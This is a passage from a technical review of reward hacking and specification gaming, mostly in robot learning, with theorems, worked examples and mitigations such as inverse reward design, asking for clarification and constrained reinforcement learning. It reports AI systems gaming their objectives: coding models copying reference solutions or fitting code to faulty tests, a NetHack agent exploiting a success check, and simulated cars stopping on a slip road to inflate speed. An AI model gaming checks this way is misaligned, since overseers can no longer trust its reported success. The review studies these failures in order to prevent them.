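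The arm that flipped the brick had only a number to increase and no concept of stacking. The hopeful argument is that a system that has learned from human writing does have that concept, and that a more capable system will better understand what people leave unsaid. Such a system should therefore recognise a loophole and do what the person meant.

Dharna and colleagues argue against a version of this hope, in which the older failures occurred because narrow systems lacked the context to see why their behaviour was undesirable. They say that models with common sense show the same failures, sometimes in more sophisticated forms. A model can know an intention without being trained to pursue it. Training strengthens whatever lowers the penalty or raises the reward. If a policy can do that without using its knowledge of the intention, the knowledge may have no effect on what it does.

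One of their cases is Motif, a 2024 system that used a language model's judgments of progress in the game NetHack to reward a separate agent. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon, and it was recorded as succeeding in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. It had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. These made every monster change its appearance at random, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the game's success check accepted it. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick. The case shows that a language model's knowledge can help a search reach an exploit, but it only partly tests the hopeful argument, because the agent itself did not understand language.

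The robot studies from 2026 are a better test. In the package task, Eureka and RDA both used GPT-5, so both drew on the same knowledge of what it means to push a package. RDA did better mainly because it showed GPT-5 what the robot had done. When Lee and colleagues added this step to Eureka on the package and charger tasks, alignment rose from 0.35 to 0.82. This partly supports the hopeful argument, since GPT-5 could recognise unintended behaviour and write code to correct it. But GPT-5's knowledge helped little when it received only statistics, and the policy that moved the humanoid had no such knowledge.

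A vision-language-action model combines knowledge and robot control in one system, so the hopeful argument should apply to it best. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a real robot performing six tasks with the same four objects in the same starting positions. The pretrained vision-language model was frozen, so robot training could not erase what it had learned. The robot still made the same motion whatever the instruction, and every attempt failed. A method that ties the instruction more closely to the action raised success to 50% for the standard instructions and 40% for reworded ones. The frozen model evidently contained information that the original policy had not learned to use.

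Training can also weaken an existing link between a robot's instructions and its actions. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a general-purpose model moved in ways that matched the instruction even when it couldn't finish the task. After training on expert demonstrations, it grasped objects better but picked up the green cube when asked for the purple one.

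Language-model agents outside robotics show the same gap. *Kevin* (2025) describes a coding model that copied the reference solution it was supposed to improve, and a stronger model that rewrote only the easy parts. *COBALT* (2026) found that even the latest models often adapted their code to faulty tests rather than to the task.

The reply is therefore right that a language model's understanding of a goal is not enough to transfer it to the robot. The RDA results show that this understanding can still correct a good deal when the design uses it to check what the robot does. But GPT-5 still had to guess that the person wanted the package pushed with both hands, and only asking the person could have settled whether that was right.

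## Why optimisation finds the gaps

Leaving a distinction out of a specification does no harm until the robot's behaviour depends on it. If a designer rewards an arm for the height of a brick's bottom face, random movements will rarely turn the brick upside down, so the designer would have little reason to doubt the reward. During training, however, an optimiser keeps whatever behaviour scores well, including loopholes such as turning the brick over.

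Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call their version of this idea the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator reduces a rich goal to a simple score, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. They developed the hypothesis mainly for language models. They describe reward hacking as an inevitable consequence, which is a stronger claim than the theorems on the subject support.

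### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose an engineer tests ten ways of gripping a mug, ten times each, and every grip has a true success rate of 60%. A typical grip will succeed about 6 times, but the best-scoring grip will succeed about 8.3 times on average. With a hundred grips, the best score will average about 9.4. If the engineer picks the grip with the best score, they are picking the one that was luckiest in testing, and it will still succeed 60% of the time in use.

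If the grips do differ in quality, picking the top scorer still helps, but less than the scores suggest. For example, if true quality and measurement error both follow bell curves of the same width, only half of the winner's lead over the average is real.

A rare loophole can do more damage. Suppose a program tries behaviours at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Ordinary behaviours have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their scores equal those values. One behaviour in 10,000 uses a loophole to score 2 but has a true value of 0. The chance that a search of n behaviours includes at least one such behaviour is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

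| Behaviours tried | Chance that the loophole wins | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 1.99 | 0.01 |

The robot gets better as the search grows to about 100 tries. After that, its true value falls while its score keeps rising, so someone who watches only the score would think the robot was still improving.

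Real training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, as in the exponential rule from the wrong-drawer experiments. It can therefore reach a loophole much sooner than blind search if behaviour close to the loophole also earns some reward, but it may never reach one surrounded by low-scoring behaviour.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

People often summarise this problem as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which it happens:

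- *Regressional:* choosing by a proxy also selects for the errors in it, as with the lucky grip.
- *Extremal:* the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary situations but not in the unusual ones where scores are highest. The Doom controller that made fireballs fade had reached situations unlike those in the recordings.
- *Causal:* the proxy and the goal usually occur together, but producing one doesn't produce the other. A brick in the gripper is high above the table, but raising the brick's bottom face doesn't put the brick in the gripper.
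- *Adversarial:* another party with different aims exploits the proxy. For example, a manufacturer that knows a buyer's test course can tune its robot to that course.

The other party can also be a learning program. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment by Dennis and colleagues (2020), in which one program set tasks for two others that were learning to control a simulated robot. The task-setter could change the resistance of the robot's joints during an attempt. Its reward was the difference between the two learners' scores. This was meant to produce tasks that one learner found hard but the other showed were possible. The task-setter appeared to tell the learners apart, applying stronger forces to one and making the task easier for the other, and the training failed. The researchers never fully established how it distinguished them.

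### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove what happens when an objective omits something the person values. They describe the world by a list of attributes and give the robot an objective that mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of every attribute;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another;
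- each attribute has a lowest possible level;
- the robot continues until its objective is as high as it can go.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. This would increase the robot's score, so the state could not be final.

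For example, a robot might have 10 units of effort to split between cleaning, c, and avoiding damage, b. Suppose the true value is √c + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, but the robot's objective includes only cleaning.

| Cleaning, c | Care, b | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

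At first, moving effort from care to cleaning helps, because the house is dirty and most of the robot's effort is still going into care. Past the even split, each further unit moved to cleaning lowers the true value, and the last unit lowers it most. Going from (9, 1) to (10, 0) adds 0.16 for extra cleaning and loses 1 point for care. An engineer who stopped testing at (5, 5) would have seen the objective and the true value rise together.

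The damage here is limited because care cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the true value can eventually fall below any level if two further conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can create the second condition. If the value of care were the natural logarithm of b instead of √b, a robot that left 0.001 units of care would produce a true value of about −3.7, and the true value could fall without limit.

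The assumption that attributes only compete is less realistic for some omissions than for others. A cleaning robot that knocks over a plant pot has more to clean, so it has some reason to be careful even if its objective doesn't include care. A robot with effort to spare can also clean more without being less careful. The theorem applies best when the robot has no spare effort and the omitted attributes don't help it achieve its objective.

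### Which proxies are safe to optimise

Some proxies are safe even though they leave things out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If one reward is the proxy and the other is the true reward, this means that switching between the two policies can raise the proxy and lower the true return. The definition of an exploitable world model has the same form.

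Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has eight possible policies. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a policy with a higher proxy score never has a lower true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner gets a value of 1 instead of 2.

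Whether a proxy can safely treat unequal things as equal also depends on their true values. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally never reverses the order of two policies. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy scores cleaning the other two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen.

The safe proxy for the attic and bedroom stops being safe if the robot can also choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, while a second cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner gets 0.6 from the first and 1.5 from the second.

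Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If a set of policies includes a policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities, a proxy is safe only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so it cannot guide training. An equivalent proxy ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward, as potential-based shaping does.

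The reason is that the expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward has one direction in that space in which the return rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other, much as with world models. Restricting the set to policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state doesn't help.

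The result from Skalse and colleagues is more hopeful for a finite list of policies, where there is a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. If the true reward is changed gradually until it reverses the order of some pair of policies, those two policies must tie before the reversal. The altered reward at the first tie is such a proxy, because it has lost a distinction but hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

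*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, the return can only rise, fall or stay constant, so a reward must rank the policies in one order, in the opposite order or all equal. It cannot make just two of several policies tie. Two policies always fail the condition, since two points always lie on a line. If A scores higher than B under the true reward, then under any other reward either A scores higher, B scores higher, or the two tie and the reward is trivial. The paper calls the omission a minor oversight that doesn't affect the broader conclusions.

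Even with the correction, the result is of limited use to a designer. It proves that a safe proxy exists, but the proof constructs that proxy from the true reward, and nobody has a formula for the true reward in a real household task.

The negative theorem, like the one for world models, is weaker than it may sound, because a single harmless reversal makes a proxy hackable. In the attic and bedroom example, the proxy ranks a pair of policies in the wrong order, but a robot that fully optimises the proxy follows neither of them. It cleans both rooms every day, which gives the owner at least 2 of the possible 3 points.

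Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They note that many reversals involve complex behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They are more worried about simple behaviour that scores low on the proxy but has high true value, because a robot may learn it early, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then lose it as training continues.

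### What happens as agents become more capable

Experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches the harmful policies. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored each policy on the reward they had chosen as the true one.

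| Fault in the proxy | Number of proxies | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the right considerations the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| It uses different considerations to stand for the same goal | 4 | 3 |
| It measures the right thing in only part of the task | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops *phase transitions*.

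In one such case, a learned policy controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the motorway traffic could keep moving.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that merging would slow all 20 cars to 25 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 continue at 30, the average speed is 28.5, so stopping scores higher. Because the stopped car never arrives, the average journey time grows without limit, but the stop barely lowers the average speed.

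A team that tested this proxy only on small networks would have judged it sound. Comparing the proxy and true rewards across attempts would not have given a reliable warning either, because the two were positively correlated for most of the proxies, even in cases where optimising the proxy lowered the true reward.

Network size was only one measure of capability, and a proxy that does no harm as one measure increases can still do harm as another does. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true one. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying did no harm as the networks grew, but longer training on it first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

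Greater capability sometimes helped. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score.

Pan and colleagues deliberately made all nine proxies faulty, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. Some results also depend on their choice of the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure because the true reward was the cost to a patient who could not easily afford treatment. A patient concerned only with health would have preferred the larger networks. None of the tasks involved a robot arm.

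### The NetHack loophole and a Minecraft counterexample

An agent can also become more capable by exploring better. This seems to be how the NetHack agent in *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found the hallucination trick, in which a monster that temporarily looked like the Oracle satisfied the game's success check. The researchers had the language model Llama 2 compare pairs of short in-game messages, and trained a reward model on its preferences. The agent learned from this reward combined with the task's own reward of 50 points for finding the Oracle.

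Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30% on the task, whereas Dharna and colleagues report 40%. Either figure looked like a breakthrough, since no one had previously reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations.

The same faulty success check had applied to earlier agents, but it looked reliable because they hadn't exploited it. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the language model's reward led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game.

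Neither reward looked dangerous by itself. An agent trained only on the language model's reward played more like a person, killing more monsters and staying alive longer. Klissarov and colleagues call it *misalignment by composition* when adding a task reward to a reward that works well alone leads the agent to behave in ways that don't serve the task's purpose.

Greater ability can also stop an agent from gaming its reward. Dharna and colleagues describe Video PreTraining, an OpenAI project from 2022 that trained agents to play Minecraft. By closing the game's inventory at the right moment, an agent could make an item appear there without crafting it. The reward counted the item as obtained, but the agent couldn't use it. An agent that had learned from a broad range of human play used this trick and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another that had learned from the opening minutes of games,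 when people reliably craft basic tools, avoided the trick.

The difference was that real tools lead to better items and larger rewards, so an agent that can already craft has little reason to fake a crafting table. Similarly, an arm that can already stack bricks has little reason to flip one. More capability therefore helps when the intended behaviour earns the most reward and the robot hasn't learned it yet, but it hurts when an exploit earns the most and only a lack of skill has kept the robot from using it, as on the slip road.

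### Does every patch lead to a new exploit?

The hide-and-seek experiment is the clearest case of one exploit following another. After the researchers enclosed the play area to stop the hiders from running away, the agents learned to force ramps through the walls and to ride on boxes.

Dharna and colleagues present the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles, as a similar case. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields recover over time. The agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of killing the enemy. In another exploit, the agents left the area where they had control, and the game's competent built-in program took over and fought for them.

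Dharna and colleagues write that the second exploit appeared after the designers had patched the first. But Jakob Foerster, whose account they quote, says it appeared in the first experiments, before the designers had added rewards for damage. If he is right, two versions of the reward each had a loophole, but the patch didn't cause the agents to find the second exploit.

A single change to the reward is sometimes enough to close a gap. Peter Whidden (2024) rewarded an agent playing Pokémon Red for reaching screens it hadn't seen before, to encourage exploration. The agent stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept changing the screen enough to earn the reward. Whidden raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

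These stories can't show how often patches work, because Dharna and colleagues collected them for being surprising. A reward that needed only one correction is unlikely to appear in such a collection.

### The argument that capable agents cause catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a consequentialist objective must contain to be safe when an extremely capable agent pursues it. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them, such as a reward for a mug being on the shelf.

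One definition of catastrophe compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. The first is a humanoid with a random, untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but mostly harmless. The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward. It would rearrange the world into whatever that reward favours, which would probably be disastrous. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V, which lies between the expected true rewards of these two robots.

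They prove that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most achievable outcome. The other term is

D = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)),

where q is the average true reward from maximising a random reward, plus half a standard deviation.

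If V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designer must supply about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. p can be that small because an outcome in this model may be a complete history of what the agent observes. The designer must write the objective before anyone knows which histories are possible, so the objective must identify enough good ones that at least one is achievable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

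The proof assumes that the objective never changes and that the agent knows its environment and fully maximises the proxy. It also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a person dislikes broken red mugs reveals nothing about broken blue ones. Real preferences have far more structure, and a short rule against breaking things covers a huge number of outcomes.

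Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups with the same reward. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if similar outcomes are about equally achievable, so that a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That condition seems doubtful for a robot arm in a kitchen, because a capable arm could nearly always reach some outcome in the group "mug on the shelf and nothing broken". That makes p close to 1, and the minimum falls to about 4 bits. The theorem then no longer shows that a short objective must fail, although such a low minimum doesn't prove that a short objective is safe.

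They also prove that a limited agent can benefit from a poor objective. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy improves on an uninformed policy, provided a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that policy. This matches the earlier table, in which a short search improved the true value and a long one destroyed it. They accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that changing the objective typically fixes them. They worry that a sufficiently capable agent has too many ways to fail for anyone to rule them all out in advance.

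### The case for correcting robots as they learn

The main objection to these pessimistic results is that engineers watch what the robot does, change the reward and train it again, rather than leaving it to optimise one reward forever. Popov and colleagues' arm flipped bricks under one version of the reward but ended up stacking them reliably. Seo and colleagues added terms to their reward only when needed, and got two real humanoids walking. Skalse and colleagues also note that, with some care, people have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

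Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell provide a theoretical basis for this approach. In their model, the person can check the state of the world at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the robot off. At each check, the person chooses the attributes for which a small improvement is currently worth the most relative to the resources it uses. The robot is then guaranteed to increase the true value until the next check, provided that it does not change the world too much in between and does not waste resources by giving up one attribute without gaining another.

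In the cleaning robot example, the outcome depends on how fast the robot changes relative to how often the owner checks. At (1, 9), a little extra cleaning is worth about three times as much as a little extra care, so the owner asks for more cleaning. If the owner checks after every unit of change, they can stop the robot at (5, 5), where the true value peaks at 4.47. If the robot shifts eight units before the next check, it reaches (9, 1), and the true value has fallen back to its starting level of 4.00. After nine units, it is 3.16. If the robot might also waste resources, the owner can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately.

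*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a repaired reward is not hackable over two policies: a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This guarantee is much weaker than one covering every policy, but it applies when engineers decide whether to replace the current policy with a newly trained one, as they often must.

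Whether an optimiser keeps finding gaps depends partly on what each correction changes. Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point restores the distinction between a lifted brick and an overturned one, so no way of turning the brick over on the table can earn the reward. A wall around the hide-and-seek arena stops agents from running away but doesn't fix the errors in the physics engine. New exploits are likely when a correction blocks one behaviour without restoring the missing distinction, and the robot can still earn more from another behaviour than from doing the task.

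Somebody also has to notice a problem before it can be corrected. It is easy to notice a car stopping on a slip road, but the arms that opened the wrong drawer were also getting better at opening the right one, so the problem didn't show in their success rate. A mistake in a simulator only wastes computing time, but a real robot may break something before the next check.

A reward that engineers have corrected many times can still fail with a stronger optimiser. They can correct only the behaviour they have seen, and a larger network may find behaviour that a smaller one never produced, as happened with the cars on the slip road.

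## Methods that narrow the gap

Engineers can correct only the failures they have seen, so several methods are designed to limit the harm from faults that nobody has noticed. A robot can treat its written reward as uncertain, ask the person what they meant, obey limits that are separate from the reward, or optimise that reward less strongly. Each method requires more computation, takes up people's time or reduces performance.

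### Treating the written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide to what the designer wants in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore has the robot treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The maps she has in mind contain no lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through any lava it meets.

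The method needs the written reward, a model of the training environment and a set of possible true rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells on a route. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote and w a candidate for the weights she really wants. The robot works out what behaviour w̃ would produce in training and records its average feature totals, φ̃. Bayes' rule then gives

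P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before the robot sees Alice's reward, and w·φ̃ is how good the training behaviour would be if w were correct. A larger β means the robot trusts Alice's skill at writing rewards more. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, which corrects for weights that make every behaviour look good.

No route in training crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w), and the robot's beliefs about that weight don't change. A reward that penalises lava and one that favours it remain equally likely if they were equally likely at the start.

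This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses. A short route crosses five dirt cells and one lava cell, and a long route crosses ten dirt cells. The lava cell is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20 points. The short route then averages −5 points and the long one −10, so a robot that maximises its expected reward still drives into the lava. But the short route scores −25 in the worst case, so a robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the long route.

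Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in grid worlds where 5% of the test cells were lava. It reliably kept the robot off the lava when the features identified each terrain type, and it also worked well when the robot had only 50 raw sensor values per cell and no feature for lava. Performance was worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of sensor values that explained behaviour planned from those labels, and judge how uncertain that sum was.

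Computing Z(w) is one obstacle to using the method on a real robot, because Z(w) covers every reward Alice might have written, and the program has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour each one would produce. The researchers could only approximate Z(w), even in a grid world. The set of candidate rewards can also be too narrow. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants.

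A more basic limit of inverse reward design is that it assumes the written reward leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Cars trained to maximise average speed stopped on the slip road during training, and inverse reward design would count that as evidence that the designer approves of stopping there. The assumption also fails when the designer misunderstands the robot, like the supervisor in *Expectation Alignment* who mixed up two switches.

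Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unexpected things that are good. It would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, and it can distinguish the two only with more information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be crucial to solving this problem.

### Asking what an instruction means

KnowNo, a system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*, decides when a robot should ask. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot proceeds as follows:

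1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The model assigns a confidence to each option.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. Engineers collect, say, 400 example situations and record the model's confidence in the correct option for each. To keep the error rate at or below 15%, they set the threshold at the 341st highest of these values. In a new situation of the same kind, the confidence in the correct option is equally likely to rank at any of 401 positions among them. The correct option therefore reaches the threshold with probability at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

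This holds even if the model's confidence is unreliable, because the robot then keeps more options and asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the system asked for help in 86% of kitchen situations, up from 67%, and the share of correct plans stayed the same.

| Test on a real robot | Asks for help | Chooses a correct plan | Completes the task |
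|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, never asks | 0% | 62% | 51% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 67% | 87% | 76% |
| Sorting food, never asks | 0% | 41% | 38% |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 58% of steps | 76% | 74% |

In the kitchen tests, the robot asked for help in two thirds of cases, which cut failures from 49% to 24%. With a simpler rule, which added options until their total confidence reached a target, the robot had to ask in 81% of cases to choose correct plans as often. Many of the test instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a household robot might need to ask less often.

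The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, so the robot can still drop the bowl. It holds only if the person answers correctly, the language model receives an accurate list of the objects, and new situations resemble the examples. Even then, it limits only the average error rate, so a robot that is right 85% of the time could make most of its mistakes with metal bowls.

### How much a question should cost

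Later work has tried to weigh questions against errors. *PACT* (2026) proposes a score for robots that assist people over many steps:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

On this score, KnowNo's kitchen robot gets 0.76/1.67 ≈ 0.46, while the robot that never asks gets 0.51. To justify its questions, KnowNo would have to complete about 85% of its tasks. That threshold may be reasonable when a mistake means fetching the wrong cup, but it is far too high when a mistake could start a fire. The score gives every error the same weight, so it leaves out a difference that matters to the person.

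A robot can ask fewer questions by choosing them well. Suppose it has to find one particular mug among eight, four of which are red. Asking whether the mug is red always halves the possibilities, which gives one bit of information. Asking whether it is the chipped one gives only about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) combines this kind of calculation with how easy a question is to answer, since a confusing question may get a wrong answer. The system keeps asking until one object is left. It found the right object 88.5% of the time on a set of 120 scenes.

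A robot may notice an ambiguity but ask the wrong question, so *SG-CoT* (2026) scores it both on whether it notices the ambiguity and on whether the final state matches the request. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the idea to a robot's possible behaviours instead of written plans. A model rates how well the outcome of each behaviour fits the instruction, and the robot can ask one question that presents the remaining options. The 2025 translator ConformalNL2LTL likewise asks its user only when a choice remains unresolved.

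All these systems depend on the robot detecting that an instruction has more than one plausible reading. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless their designers prompt them to seek clarification. GPT-5, for example, treated a guess as obvious when it assumed that the humanoid should push the package with both hands. A system that does this has no reason to ask for clarification.

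### Learning preferences from fewer comparisons

Some preferences are easier to recognise than to describe. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that picks up a bag of chips by squeezing the middle, although its user wants the chips intact. The user can rank videos of the robot, but collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

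Their method, like the one in *What Matters to You?*, uses the rankings only to adjust the robot's image embedding. If the user ranks video A above B and B above C, training makes A's embedding closer to B's than to C's. The reward for a new video then depends on how closely its embeddings match those of behaviour the user prefers. The researchers built this reward from 20 real rankings per task, used it to generate many artificial rankings, and retrained the policy on those. In three tasks on a real arm, this needed a fifth as much human preference data.

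The artificial rankings contain no new information about the user. If none of the 20 real rankings involved a torn bag, the program has to guess how the user feels about one, and it may repeat a wrong guess in thousands of artificial comparisons. The user also ranks only what the videos show, like the people who approved of the gripper hovering in front of an object.

### Setting limits separately

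*Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps harm separate from the reward, so that a robot cannot make up for damage by working faster. The designer supplies a reward R, a cost C and a limit d, and the algorithm looks for the policy that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R and J_C are the expected totals of reward and cost. A common way to solve this is to maximise J_R(π) − λJ_C(π). The algorithm raises the price λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy has room to spare. If λ stays fixed, the cost is just another penalty in the reward, and a large enough reward can still outweigh it.

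*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) reports an experiment on how constrained reinforcement learning affects a known loophole. The environment is a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The agent can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or throw a rug over it. The proxy reward counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

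Osei trained one agent on the proxy, then trained a second with a penalty of 2 for each covered cell and for dirt the agent was still carrying at the end of an episode.

| Final policy | Proxy reward | Dirt in the bin | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| With penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The proxy could not tell the two agents apart. The costs could, because every unit of dirt that stops showing ends up under a rug, in the bin or in the agent's hold. For any episode,

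increase in proxy = dirt delivered + cost,

where the cost is 1 for each covered cell and 1 for undelivered dirt. The agent with penalties had an increase of 3, made up of two deliveries and one unit it picked up but never delivered. The paper describes this agent as free of abandonment, but its own count disagrees. The count for the other agent looks wrong too. It gives an increase of 2, although a proxy reward of 23 in this grid means that three dirty cells had stopped looking dirty.

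Besides the penalties, the second agent had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards that of the first agent even with the penalties in place. The penalties probably discouraged the agent from using the rug, while the demonstrations taught it to use the bin. The experiment also used only one layout.

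The accounting rule would support a stronger guarantee if the program stopped the agent once its cost reached a hard limit K. Deliveries could then never fall short of the increase in the proxy by more than K. Osei proves this but did not train an agent with such a limit, since λ was fixed. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent cleans, because an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

The rule works because the grid offers only two ways to cheat and the designer knew both. A real cleaning robot could also push dirt under a sofa or block its own camera, and neither would add to the cost. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that constrained reinforcement learning only replaces the problem of designing a reward with the problem of specifying constraints and weights. A broad constraint can cover more cases, but it may stop the robot from doing its task, as the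 rule against moving any unnamed object nearly did in the drawer experiments.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer who can't list every bad behaviour may still have a policy that behaves acceptably, such as one that imitates human drivers. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the *base policy*. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and they define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

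On ordinary roads, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter journey times. The correlation no longer holds when cars stop indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. The remedy is to optimise the proxy (average speed) while penalising behaviour that is rare under the base policy (human driving).

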